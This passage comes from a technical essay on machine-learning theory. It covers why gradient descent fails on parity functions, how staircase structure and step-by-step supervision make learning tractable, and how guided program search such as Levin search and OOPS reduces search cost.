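The 2^n parities are uncorrelated with one another, and each has an average square of 1. They behave like perpendicular axes, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squares of g_j's correlations with all of them add up to the average of g_j(x)^2. If the target is a random parity, the expected square is this total divided by 2^n. Adding up over all parameters gives

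variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G^2 / 2^n,

where G^2 is the sum of the averages of g_j(x)^2. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved this for any family of uncorrelated targets, with the number of targets in place of 2^n. The bound holds at every parameter setting of every network, however wide or deep.

For n = 30, there are about 1.07 billion parities, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically at most G/32,768. A batch of B examples estimates the gradient with a random error of roughly G/√B. This error is larger than the part that depends on the target unless the batch has about a billion examples, as many as there are different inputs. For n = 100, the batch would need about 10^30 examples.

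Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks on random parities. Each network had one hidden layer of 10n units, more than enough to represent any parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and at around n = 30, the networks did no better than guessing even after a reasonable training time.

The bound is an average over targets, so the gradient may still depend strongly on a few of them. For each parameter, the squared correlations have a fixed total, and the network's design and current parameters determine how that total is divided among the parities.

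### Learning from averages

In 1998, Michael Kearns published a study of learners that never see individual examples. Such a learner makes statistical queries, in which it picks a function of the input and the label, with values between -1 and 1, and receives the function's average with an error of up to τ. Each component of the gradient over the full data is such an average, so full gradient descent with slightly inexact arithmetic is a statistical-query learner.

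We can count how many queries parity requires. By the argument above, a query's squared correlations with all the parities sum to at most 1, so at most 1/τ^2 parities can move the answer by more than τ. For all the others, the same default answer is within the permitted error, so it doesn't help the learner tell them apart.

With τ = 0.01, one query rules out at most 10,000 parities, so for n = 100 the learner needs about 10^26 queries. Each gradient for a million parameters answers a million queries, so training still takes about 10^20 steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a statistical-query learner for arbitrary parities needs either exponentially many queries or exponentially small errors in the answers.

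### Three ways to find the set

A learner that can look at single examples has a much faster method. Return to 0s and 1s, and let s_i be 1 if bit i belongs to the hidden set and 0 otherwise. The label is then the remainder of

s_1 × x_1 + s_2 × x_2 + ... + s_n × x_n

after division by 2, so every example gives a linear equation for the unknowns. Suppose n = 3 and the input 110 has the label 1, 011 has the label 1, and 111 has the label 0. The equations are s_1 + s_2 = 1, s_2 + s_3 = 1 and s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 0. Subtracting the first from the third gives s_3 = 1 (since -1 and 1 leave the same remainder). Then s_2 = 0 and s_1 = 1, and the hidden set consists of bits 1 and 3.

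This is Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations. It needs slightly more than n examples and about n^3 steps. Trying every set needs no more examples, but it takes up to 2^n trials. That is feasible for n = 30. For n = 100, it would take trillions of years, while elimination would take a millisecond.

The bound on the variance concerns a random parity and leaves open whether a network can learn a particular one. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) studies gradient descent with small random perturbations and Gaussian starting values (random numbers from a bell curve), which are a standard choice. It shows that for any fixed parity, including the parity of all n bits, the number of steps needed to lower the loss noticeably grows exponentially with the size of the set.

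The program for that parity is a loop whose length doesn't depend on n, so Levin search finds it in a fixed, though possibly enormous, multiple of the program's running time. For large enough n, Levin search is therefore faster than this kind of training. A different network design can reverse the result. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits.

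Gaussian elimination fails when a few labels are wrong, because each subtraction combines the errors of two equations. The best-known method for noisy parity, by Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman, takes less than exponential time but more than polynomial time. Gradient descent has difficulty learning parity even when every label is correct.

### Flat ground instead of traps

Gradient descent got stuck in traps in the ring puzzle, but Furman and colleagues proved that parity can be hard even without such traps. They studied tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs along a tree. Each node's output is linear in each of its inputs separately but can contain products of them. Such a network can compute any logical formula that uses each input once, including parity.

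If the network can express the target exactly, and its parameters are as small as possible for the function it currently computes, then every local minimum has zero loss. The researchers checked this theorem with the proof assistant Lean. They also show that idealised gradient descent preserves the condition on parameter size, which small starting values roughly meet.

One saddle on the way to parity is unusually flat. Within a distance r of an ordinary saddle, the loss can fall by about r^2. Near this one, it can fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). With n = 32 and r = 0.1, and ignoring constants, that is 10^-17 instead of 0.01. A downhill path exists, but it starts out so flat that gradient descent could take an extremely long time to follow it.

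Even if extra parameters turn traps into saddles, training may not get faster, since a flat enough saddle can delay it for as long as a trap would. Furman and colleagues have proved that parity produces such saddles in tree tensor networks, but they have not proved this for the networks people normally use. They conjecture that other hard targets also produce such saddles.

### When only a few bits count

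Gradient descent succeeds when the hidden set contains only a small number k of the n bits. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on such sparse parities, with n = 10, 20 or 30 and k = 2, 3 or 4. The networks included ordinary ones with one hidden layer of 10 to 1,000 units, single units with a wave-shaped response, and small transformers. Every combination worked with batches of 1 to 1,024 examples, except that the transformers and the narrowest networks needed larger batches. A combination counted as working if at least a fifth of 25 runs reached full accuracy within 100,000 steps at the best of four step sizes.

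The number of steps grew roughly like n raised to a multiple of k. The error typically stayed near 50 per cent for most of each run, then fell abruptly. Barak and colleagues found good evidence that this was not a random search finally getting lucky, although it looks like one. None of a million runs succeeded very early, whereas some random searches would have. Runs from the same starting values took similar times even when they saw different examples. The parameters also moved steadily away from their starting values long before the error changed.

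The progress comes from the small part of the gradient that depends on the target. Take a single unit that outputs the sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, with all its parameters equal to 1. Write the bits as +1 and -1 again, and let the loss be minus the average of label times output. The slope for parameter i is then minus the average of

label × x_i × (1 if the sum of the inputs is positive, else 0).

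Multiplying the label by x_i leaves a parity of k - 1 bits if bit i is in the hidden set, because that bit cancels, and a parity of k + 1 bits if it is not. The last factor is a majority vote of the inputs, which correlates more strongly with parities of few bits than with parities of many.

With n = 31 bits, of which k = 2 are relevant, the slopes have a size of about 0.072 for the relevant bits and 0.0025 for the other 29. About 1,000 examples are enough to see the difference. With k = 4, the sizes are 0.0025 and 0.0003, and seeing the difference takes about 700,000 examples. In general, the number of examples needed grows like n^(k-1).

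Barak and colleagues used this to prove that SGD learns sparse parities, but the proof requires starting values of +1 and -1 and batches of about n^k examples. In their experiments, SGD also learned them with other starting values and with batches of one example, which the proof doesn't cover.

### The price of naming k bits

There are fewer than n^k ways to choose k of n bits, so naming the hidden set takes at most k × log2 n bits. If the code for computing a parity takes c bits, the whole program has about c + k × log2 n bits, and Levin search takes about

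2^(c + k × log2 n) = 2^c × n^k

times the program's running time. The exponential cost of program search has become a power of n, and it is the same kind of power that appears in the experiments with SGD. Gradient descent has no large advantage here that needs explaining.

For n = 30 and k = 4, there are 27,405 possible sets, and a wrong set fails after two examples on average, so trying them all takes a few hundred thousand operations. A network with 10 hidden units needs about 2,000 operations per example by the formula for training compute, so a run of 100,000 steps with one example each takes 2 × 10^8. That comparison favours the search because it only has to consider parities. If Levin search also had to find 20 bits of code, it would need a million times as many operations, which is more than the network needs. But this factor, 2^c for c bits of code, stays the same as n and k grow.

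Later work hasn't found a better rate for standard networks. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture that fully connected networks of limited size, initialized with no preferred direction, need at least on the order of n^(k-1) steps. Researchers have proved this bound under particular assumptions. For larger n, Barak and colleagues' networks did worse than the power law from smaller problems predicted.

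The test problems have also stayed small. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025), which proposes a faster training method, tests it on parities of 2 of 400 bits, 3 of 100 and 4 of 50. Each problem has between 80,000 and 230,000 possible sets of bits, and a computer can try them all in well under a second. With 10 of 1,000 bits, there are 2.6 × 10^23 sets, but Gaussian elimination on clean data would take only about a billion steps.

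### A network that runs another algorithm

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved a theorem that seems to contradict all this. With a network of polynomial size, a polynomial number of steps and batches of a single example, SGD can learn everything that any polynomial-time method can learn from examples. This includes dense parities, in which the hidden set is a large part of the input. They also proved that full gradient descent fails on parities for large n if it takes fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, even when the random noise added to each step has a variance of only 2^(-n/10).

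Individual examples contain the equations that Gaussian elimination needs, but averaging over all inputs removes them. Suppose we fit the formula w_1 × x_1 + ... + w_n × x_n using squared error, starting with all parameters at 0. After one example with label y, the slope for w_i is -2 × y × x_i, so a single step writes the example into the parameters. If we average over all inputs instead, every slope is 0 for any parity of two or more bits.

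Abbe and Sandon's network uses some of its parameters as memory and the rest as a fixed circuit that carries out a learning algorithm. They designed it so that each SGD step writes the right values into the memory and leaves the circuit intact. To learn parities, the circuit performs Gaussian elimination.

In practice, batches have more than one example and computers round their numbers. In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) worked out how batch size and rounding together affect what SGD can learn. Replacing one example in a batch of b changes the average gradient by about 1/b, which is lost unless the rounding is finer than that. If gradients are accurate to within ρ, SGD can emulate any learner that uses examples as long as b is below 1/(8ρ). When b is well above log(n)/ρ^2, SGD can learn no more than statistical-query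 algorithms can. With ρ = 1/1,024, the first limit is 128 examples and the second is over a million. Greater precision raises both limits, and with enough precision even full gradient descent can emulate any learner that uses examples.

Everyday training often uses batches below the first limit, so the lower bounds for statistical queries don't strictly apply to it. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) notes that its limits on learning the function apply to full gradient descent but not to SGD with single examples. The Möbius function indicates whether a number with no repeated prime factors has an even or odd number of them.

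*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) calls the link between these bounds and the difficulty of learning in practice "merely a heuristic". It describes a problem for which the bounds suggest that the number of examples must grow as a power of the input size, but SGD easily solves it with a number that grows as the logarithm of the input size.

Even so, the emulation doesn't explain why ordinary training works. The same paper rightly calls Abbe and Sandon's kind of network "extremely unnatural", since nobody initializes a language model with a circuit for Gaussian elimination. The theorem shows that SGD can carry out computation, but the learning comes from the algorithm that the designer encoded in the starting values.

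Abbe and Sandon add that a single network could emulate a general method that learns everything learnable within a chosen polynomial limit. The obvious general method is to try all short learning programs, as Levin search does. The computation required would then again include a constant factor exponential in program length.

### Starting values and inputs

The choice of starting values matters even when they are less artificial. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) studies parities of all but a few input bits. A network with one hidden layer learns them perfectly if each starting value is randomly +1 or -1. With Gaussian starting values, limited-precision gradient descent fails, at least for the loss the paper analyses.

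We can see why for the parity of all the bits. If we flip the signs of some inputs and add them all up, we can work out from the sum how many terms are -1, and so their product. A hidden unit whose weights start at +1 or -1 computes such a sum before any training. With Gaussian weights, the terms have different sizes, so the sum no longer gives a simple count.

The bound on the variance allows this exception because only n parities leave out exactly one bit. For n = 30, the bound is G^2 divided by 30 instead of by a billion. For dense parities that also leave out many bits, the paper cites a proof that no starting values help if batches are large and precision is limited. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) studies how a network's internal features develop during training. It measures their variety by an "effective width", which controls both what the network can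 approximate and what information its gradients carry.

All the hard cases above have uniform inputs, in which every bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose instead that each bit is 1 only a quarter of the time, and the target is the parity of three bits. The label is then 1 in 62.5 per cent of cases when a given one of those three bits is 1, and in 37.5 per cent when it is 0. The other bits have no effect on the label, so gradient descent can find the relevant bits one at a time.

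This gap of 25 percentage points halves with every bit added to the set, but it doesn't depend on n. With 10 relevant bits among 1,000, the gap is about 0.2 points, and about 20 million examples are enough to detect it. On uniform inputs, by contrast, the label has no correlation with any single bit, so a learner that relies on averages has to search through all 2.6 × 10^23 possible sets of 10 bits.

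Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks learn parities efficiently when the inputs have helpful structure. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (2025) finds that parities are hard for gradient descent when it must succeed on every input distribution, but need not be hard for one known distribution. Photographs and text are far from uniform, so we can infer little about them from failure on uniform parities. Intermediate labels can make parity easy even on uniform inputs, because they reward a learner for getting part of the answer right.

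## Learning by stages: targets whose parts can be learned one at a time

A learner that has found 14 of the 15 relevant bits in a parity problem still predicts no better than chance. With many other rules, partial knowledge improves predictions. Someone who knows only that English uses "e" more often than "z" can predict text better than by guessing, and knowing some common words helps further. If partial solutions to natural data help in the same way, gradient descent could build a long program piece by piece instead of all at once. That might be the insight we are said to lack about why deep learning is practical and Solomonoff induction is not.

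### A staircase among fifty inputs

Suppose there are 50 input bits, each +1 or -1 with equal probability, and the target is

h = x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 + ... + x1x2x3x4x5x6.

The learner doesn't know which six of the 50 inputs matter, or in which order they enter. There are 50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46 × 45 possible answers, or about 11.4 billion. A learner that has to guess the whole rule at once may need that many tests.

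But a learner can also find the rule in stages. The average of h × x_i is 1 for x1, the input that stands alone in the first term, and 0 for the other 49 inputs, and a few hundred examples are enough to see the difference. Once the learner has found x1, it can test the products x1x_i in the same way, and only x1x2 gives a nonzero average. The six stages take at most 50 + 49 + 48 + 47 + 46 + 45 = 285 tests.

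Each stage also lowers the loss. The six terms are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, so a predictor that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of 6. Learning each term reduces that error by 1.

A network can go through these stages without being programmed to. Suppose a hidden unit so far responds only to x1. Its sensitivity to a small change in its input then depends on x1, and we can write it as a + b × x1. The slope for the unit's parameter on another input x_i therefore contains b times the average of h × x1 × x_i, which is the average tested in the second stage. Before the unit responded to x1, b was 0 and the slope carried no information about x2.

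Suppose a rule takes 100 bits to write down, in ten pieces of 10 bits each. Guessing the whole rule at once takes up to 2^100 trials, or about 10^30. If the learner gets separate feedback on each piece, 10 × 2^10 = 10,240 trials are enough. The number of trials still grows exponentially, but with the length of the longest piece rather than the length of the rule.

Any method that keeps partial solutions can benefit when a target's parts can be learned one at a time. Levin search can't, because it discards programs that are only partly right, but a search that extended the best program so far would also find the staircase in 285 tests. Gradient descent has the added advantage that nobody has to specify the parts.

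### The largest leap

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, worked out which targets a network can learn in this way from a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs n. Any function of bits is a weighted sum of products like those above. It has the merged-staircase property if we can order its products so that each one introduces at most one new input. For example, x1 + x1x2 + x2x3 and x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x1x2x3x4 both have the property. The single product x1x2x3 doesn't, because it introduces three inputs at once.

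They proved that the property is necessary for very wide networks with one hidden layer, when the hidden units change substantially during training and SGD sees each example once. It is also nearly sufficient. Training fails on certain symmetric functions that have the property, but if we draw the coefficients of the products at random, the probability of getting such a function is zero.

Lazy training only combines fixed features, so it can't take advantage of the staircase. Such a method needs on the order of n^3 examples to learn x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, as many as for x1x2x3 alone.

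Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the idea to larger steps. They order the products so that the largest number of new inputs in any one step is as small as possible, and call that number the leap. They conjecture that SGD with fresh examples takes about n^(leap - 1) steps, or about n steps if the leap is 1. For 50 inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

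| Target | Leap | Steps of SGD |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x1x2 + ... + x1x2x3x4x5x6 | 1 | 50 |
| x1x2x3 + x1x2x3x4x5x6 | 3 | 2,500 |
| x1x2x3x4x5x6 | 6 | about 310 million |

Adding one shorter product to the target therefore reduces the number of steps by a factor of 125,000. The product of six inputs by itself is a sparse parity, on which SGD does worse than trying all 15.9 million sets of six inputs.

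In one of their experiments, a network with 300 hidden units and 100 inputs learned a sum of four products, with 1, 5, 9 and 14 factors. Each product contains the previous one, so the leaps are 1, 4, 4 and 5. The loss stayed level for long periods and dropped each time the network learned another product. Under the conjecture, the longest of these periods would last about 100^4 = 10^8 steps, while learning the product of 14 factors alone would take about 100^13 = 10^26 steps.

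The conjecture covers fully connected networks of any depth whose starting values have no preferred direction. Abbe and colleagues proved a narrower result for networks with one hidden layer, a particular class of functions on Gaussian inputs, and a modified form of SGD that trains one layer at a time and keeps the parameters within limits. Their proof shows learning in stages only for cases where the leaps get larger during training. They also proved that no method that relies only on correlations with the target can do substantially better on such functions.

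Both theories assume that the number of relevant inputs stays mostly fixed as the total number grows. This holds for a target that depends on six inputs, whether the total is 50 or a million, but not for a sentence whose meaning depends on every word.

### Rules built in layers

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) studies artificial data in which every input matters. Its random hierarchy model generates a string of symbols from a class label, much as a grammar generates a sentence. The model's rules replace the label with one of m equivalent groups of s symbols, which the paper calls synonyms. They then replace each symbol with one of m equivalent groups of s lower-level symbols, and so on for L rounds. No group belongs to two different symbols, so the final string always determines the label. The network is trained only on strings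 and their labels, and has to learn to classify new strings.

The string has s^L symbols. In the experiments, networks with more than L layers needed about

number of classes × m^L

examples to bring their error down to a tenth of the error from guessing. Two-layer networks needed a fixed share of all possible strings, even just to get the error down to 70 per cent of that from guessing. With groups of two, and with eight classes, eight symbols per level and eight synonyms per symbol, these formulas give:

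| Rounds | Symbols in the string | Examples for a deep network | All possible strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 2.8 × 10^14 |
| 5 | 32 | 262,144 | 7.9 × 10^28 |

Each time the string doubles in length, a deep network needs eight times as many examples, so the number of examples grows as the cube of the length. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. For two-layer networks, Cagnetta and colleagues report measurements on strings of four symbols, varying the number of symbols per level, so it is an extrapolation that the number of examples these networks need grows exponentially with length.

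Deep networks succeed because synonyms have the same correlations with the label. Since the rules are random, a given pair of symbols is more common in some classes than in others, and its synonyms are distributed across the classes in the same way. Once there are enough examples to measure these correlations, a network can treat synonyms alike, which in effect replaces each pair with one higher-level symbol and halves the length of the string. The researchers tested this by swapping synonyms in the inputs of trained networks. The hidden layers stopped reacting to the swaps at about the number of training examples the networks needed to learn the task.

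The formula for deep networks comes from experiments and from a calculation of when the correlations become detectable. Cagnetta and colleagues also proved that a simplified network trained by gradient descent learns to ignore the swaps at that point. Deep networks in the lazy regime needed exponentially many examples, even when their layers matched the levels of the rules. An algorithm that repeatedly groups symbols into clusters, without gradient descent, can also learn similar data.

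A hierarchy alone doesn't guarantee that a target can be learned in stages. Suppose there are two symbols, 0 and 1, and every rule replaces 0 with 00 or 11, and 1 with 01 or 10. The model allows these rules, and they make the label the parity of the whole string. No smaller part of the string correlates with the label, so the method above has no correlations to use. The result for deep networks is about typical random rules, and most of these do leave such correlations when there are many symbols.

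### When people supply the steps

If the data provide no training signal for partial solutions, a teacher can add one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with small images, each showing a line that slopes up or down. The network received k images at once and had to classify the number of downward slopes as even or odd. One part of the network processed each image separately, and a second part combined the results.

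Trained only on the final answers, the network learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. When training also included the correct slope for each image, the network learned the task within 2,500 steps for every k tested.

Training fails at three images, even though each half of the task is easy, because the final label provides a useful signal for learning the slopes only once the network has nearly learned them. If the first part's answers have a correlation of c with the true slopes, the product of its answers for three independent images has a correlation of c^3 with the final label. Improving c from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the product's correlation from 0.001 to 0.008, a gain that is hard to detect in noisy gradients. Improving c from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it from 0.51 to 0.73.

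*Limits of End-to-End Learning* (2017) describes a similar breakdown in networks with extra modules stacked on top of a classifier for handwritten digits. Training succeeded in one run out of ten with three modules and never with four.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that intermediate labels make dense parities learnable. When 16 of 32 input bits are relevant, the learner sees the parities of eight pairs of relevant bits, then of four groups of four, then of two groups of eight, and finally of all 16. There are about 601 million ways to choose 16 bits out of 32, but only 496 ways to choose a pair. A search that used the labels would need at most about 4,100 tests.

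They prove that a simple recurrent network trained with these labels learns the parity in a polynomial number of steps. The network receives the correct earlier results as input during training, but has to use its own results afterwards. In an experiment, a transformer learned the 32-bit task easily with the labels but made no progress without them in more than two million steps.

Wies and colleagues extended the theorem to every function that a program can compute in polynomial time, provided the learner sees the output of every gate in a circuit for the function. This includes ciphers, which no fast learner can predict from inputs and outputs alone if one-way functions exist. The gate outputs reveal the key, so the learner doesn't have to search for it. AES, for example, begins by combining each input bit with one bit of the key, so anyone who sees the input and the result of this first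 operation can read off all 128 bits of the key.

Errors can add up over many steps, but the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the chances of an error at each step. For a circuit with 50,000 gates, an error rate of 2 × 10^-7 per gate keeps that chance to at most 1 per cent.

Learning from steps can be very fast if the network's design helps enough. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a one-layer transformer can learn any parity in a single gradient update if training supplies the correct intermediate parities. Their network contains a fixed function that turns the average of two bits into their product. Two equal bits average to +1 or -1, which the function maps to 1, and two different bits average to 0, which it maps to -1. Training only has to find which two positions to average at each step. They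 also showed that the network can learn from its own intermediate results in a logarithmic number of updates if it uses additional data to check those results.

A more general theory separates how much data the steps save from how much computation they save. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) consider a learner that has to find a rule for producing the next token, where applying the rule T times gives the answer. If we know only the VC dimension of the set of possible rules, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to T when the learner sees only answers. When it sees every step, the number grows at most in proportion to log T, because each example contains T applications of the rule.

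If the rules are programs of L bits, there are at most 2^L of them, so a number of examples proportional to L is enough whether or not the learner sees the steps. For short programs, then, seeing the steps mainly reduces computation. If a fast routine can find a rule that fits given examples of single steps, the learner can use it to learn from complete chains in polynomial time, but learning from answers alone may still be hard. Joshi and colleagues also constructed a simple class of next-token rules that can express any computation, and a fast learner can find these rules from complete chains.

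These results show that long programs can be easy to learn once each step has its own target, and that most of the difficulty lies in finding the steps. They don't explain how a network finds a program from raw data by itself.

### Downhill paths between programs

Furman tentatively suggests that networks find the steps because related programs lie close together in parameter space. He starts from the fact that common losses are bowl-shaped as functions of the network's outputs. If the outputs moved in a straight line from their present values to the correct ones, the squared error would fall all the way, reaching a quarter of its original value at the halfway point.

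Training changes a network's parameters, and the parameter-function map determines how its outputs can change as a result. Furman suggests that, under this map, fairly direct paths connect programs that share parts, and simpler programs lie on the way to more complex ones. Gradient descent could then move from program to program without trying them all. He calls the idea speculative and imprecise.

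Parity shows that shared parts aren't enough. Let p14 be the parity of 14 bits and p15 the parity of the same bits and one more. A program for one needs only a small change to compute the other. Suppose a network outputs a × p14 and the target is p15. The two parities are uncorrelated, so the mean squared error is

a^2 + 1.

The error is 2 when the network computes p14 in full and 1 when the network outputs 0. Gradient descent would therefore reduce a and remove a program that is only one bit short of the right one. If the target is p14 + p15 instead, the error is (a - 1)^2 + 1, which is lowest when a = 1, so the network keeps p14 and can build on it.

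The two cases use the same programs and network and differ only in the target. So whether a simpler program lies on a downhill path depends on the data as well as on the parameter-function map. Furman's hypothesis can hold only for targets where the intermediate programs reduce the loss, and he expects it to apply only to targets with a certain structure.

Even a downhill path may be useless if it is too flat, as with the saddle on the way to parity. The hypothesis must therefore include the condition that the loss falls fast enough along the path to be detected with a batch of reasonable size.

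To test the hypothesis, researchers would need a measure of how closely two programs are related that doesn't refer to training, such as the number of gates in which they differ. If "related" just meant "easy to reach by training", no experiment could refute the hypothesis. They could then train a network on one program, continue training it on a second program that extends the first, and compare this with starting from an unrelated program of the same length. If starting from the related program saved no training steps on average, even for targets that reward both programs, the hypothesis would be false for that measure.

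Another test would change the data instead, by selecting training examples so that the full rule still holds but its simpler parts no longer help predict the answer. If networks learned the rule just as fast from these examples, rewards for partial solutions would not explain their success.

### Do natural data reward partial solutions?

The staircase theorems assume independent inputs and a few relevant variables, and no one claims to have found the random hierarchy model's rules in photographs. Wies and colleagues concede that we understand very little about which tasks practical networks can learn without help and which need to be broken into steps.

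A more basic objection is that we may be inferring the structure of natural data from the success it is supposed to explain. Cagnetta and colleagues, for example, conclude that learnable tasks must be highly structured because networks learn them from far fewer examples than an arbitrary function would require. By one estimate, the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, vary in about 50 independent ways. Learning an arbitrary continuous function of 50 variables would take more than 10^20 examples, but ImageNet has only about 10^7.

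Like Furman's argument against curve fitting, this doesn't tell us what the structure is. The random hierarchy model shows that some familiar candidates aren't necessary. Deep networks learn it even though its strings need not be confined to a small region of the space of possible inputs, changing one symbol can change the label, and the label depends on every symbol. A hierarchy is therefore a possible explanation for photographs, but the model doesn't show that it is the right one.

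Claude Shannon's 1951 estimates for printed English give evidence, independent of neural networks, that a learner can predict text better by picking up short-range patterns, long before it understands a sentence. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits of information. Knowing how common each letter is reduces this to 4.14 bits, also knowing the previous letter reduces it to 3.56, and knowing the previous two reduces it to about 3.3. Shannon's figures don't show whether a learner can also reach grammar, or the ability to follow an argument, by small steps from there.

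For images, Furman relies on a 2020 study of the classifier InceptionV1 by Chris Olah and colleagues. They found units that detect edges and curves in the early layers and units that detect wheels and windows in later ones. A unit that detects cars draws on the units for wheels, windows and car bodies. Each training image had a single label, with no labels for the parts of a car. Detecting these parts evidently helped the network, which supports the idea that images can be recognised in stages. However, a layered network has to compute its answer in stages whatever the data are like, and the finished circuit doesn't show whether each part lowered the loss when it first appeared.

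In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016), Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick gave a reason from physics to expect such structure. The basic laws of physics involve simple formulas, mostly local interactions and many symmetries. Complex objects also tend to arise through a sequence of simpler steps, and a deep network can undo these steps one layer at a time. This argument avoids the circularity because the evidence for the laws of physics doesn't depend on neural networks.

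But the argument mainly concerns what a network of moderate size can represent rather than what it can learn. A computer encrypting a message also obeys the laws of physics and works in simple local steps. To explain learning, we would need to show that natural processes, unlike ciphers, leave detectable traces of their intermediate stages in the data.

For some ordinary tasks, the final answers seem to give too little information about the intermediate steps. Wies and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model learned to add eight-digit numbers. It was right about 35 per cent of the time when trained on sums and answers alone, and more than 99 per cent of the time when the training text also contained the intermediate calculations. A model that knows only part of the method can still get some digits right, since the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the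 two numbers. But the model learned to carry from column to column much more easily when people who already knew how to add had written out the steps.

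## Program search guided by earlier learning

Levin search spends a fraction 2^-|p| of its time on a program of |p| bits, no matter how many similar problems it has solved. Someone who has written many sorting routines starts the next one with a good idea of what it will contain. If earlier learning could give program search the same advantage, its exponential running time might shrink enough to be practical, and this could explain why deep learning needs comparatively little compute.

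If a guide assigns probability q to the right program, at most 1/q programs can have a probability of q or more, because the probabilities add up to at most 1. Trying programs from the most probable down therefore finds the right one within 1/q trials. Without a guide, finding a 100-bit program takes up to 2^100 trials. If a guide assigns it a probability of 2^-20, about a million trials are enough.

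The guide doesn't have to be very accurate for this. Suppose a program has ten pieces of 10 bits each, so a blind guess at a piece is right one time in 1,024. A guide that gives each correct piece a probability of 1/4 gives the whole program a probability of (1/4)^10 = 2^-20. But the same guide gives a program of a hundred such pieces a probability of only 2^-200. The number of trials still grows exponentially with the number of pieces, though more slowly than with blind guessing.

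### Learning from easier tasks

Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* extends Levin search to a series of tasks. The system, OOPS, builds programs one instruction at a time and gives each program running time in proportion to its probability. OOPS permanently stores any program that solves a task. It then spends half its time on programs that continue the latest successful one, and half on new programs that can copy stored code. A program can also change the probabilities of its own remaining instructions.

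Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^n - 1 moves, but a short recursive program generates it for any n. With a language of 71 instructions, OOPS didn't solve the puzzle for more than three disks in a week.

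He then had OOPS start with an easier series of tasks, writing k ones followed by k twos, and added two instructions for them. Within about 0.3 days, OOPS found a recursive program that worked for every k. About three days later, it found a general program for the Towers of Hanoi, which solved the puzzle for up to 30 disks. Thirty disks require more than a billion moves.

The Hanoi program has ten instructions. The first three make the instructions from the earlier recursive program more probable, and the other seven define the Hanoi procedure. The whole program had a probability of 9.3 × 10^-11, or about 2^-33. Without the earlier program, those seven instructions alone would have had a probability of 4.5 × 10^-14, or about 2^-44. Solving the easier tasks first therefore saved about 11 bits, and Schmidhuber estimates that this made the search roughly a thousand times faster.

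Human knowledge could have saved more. Schmidhuber calculated that if he had limited the language to the seven instructions that the solution needs, those instructions would have had a probability of 1.2 × 10^-6, or about 2^-20. Choosing the language with hindsight would thus have saved about 25 bits. He had already made the instructions for moving disks easy to reach and told the system how many disks there were.

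### A guarantee for guided search

Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, adapted Levin search to problems that take a series of moves. Their method, Levin tree search, uses a guide that assigns a probability to every possible move. A series of moves has the product of its moves' probabilities. The search always extends the series for which

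number of moves / probability

is smallest. If the solution has d moves and a probability of q, the search examines at most d/q series before it finds the solution.

To prove this, let c = d/q. Until the search finds the solution, it examines only series whose ratio is at most c. A branch of the search tree that ends at a probability of π therefore has at most c × π nodes. These end probabilities add up to at most 1 across all branches, so the whole tree has at most c nodes. If the search divided by the probability alone, it could follow one branch of near-certain moves forever.

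For a solution of 40 moves with four options at each move, a guide that gives every option equal probability has an upper bound of about 5 × 10^25. A guide that assigns 0.9 to each right move lowers the bound to about 2,700. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) adds a lower bound, which for the equal-probability guide is about 4 × 10^23, or about 1/120 of the upper bound. In *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026), the moves are intermediate thoughts that a language model proposes, and the same upper bound applies.

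Orseau and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Their guide was a neural network trained by trial and error on other levels. Playing each level once without search, the network solved about 65 per cent of them. With Levin tree search, it solved all 1,000 and examined 6.6 million positions in total. With a guide that rated every move equally, the search solved only 88 levels within a limit of 100,000 positions per level.

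A guide can also make the search much longer: if it assigns a probability of one in a million to a single necessary move, the bound rises a millionfold. Mixing 1 per cent random choice into the Sokoban network's probabilities reduced the total search from 6.6 to 5.0 million positions, mostly on the hardest levels. Another safeguard is to average the probabilities that two guides give to whole solutions, which keeps the bound to at most twice that of the better guide.

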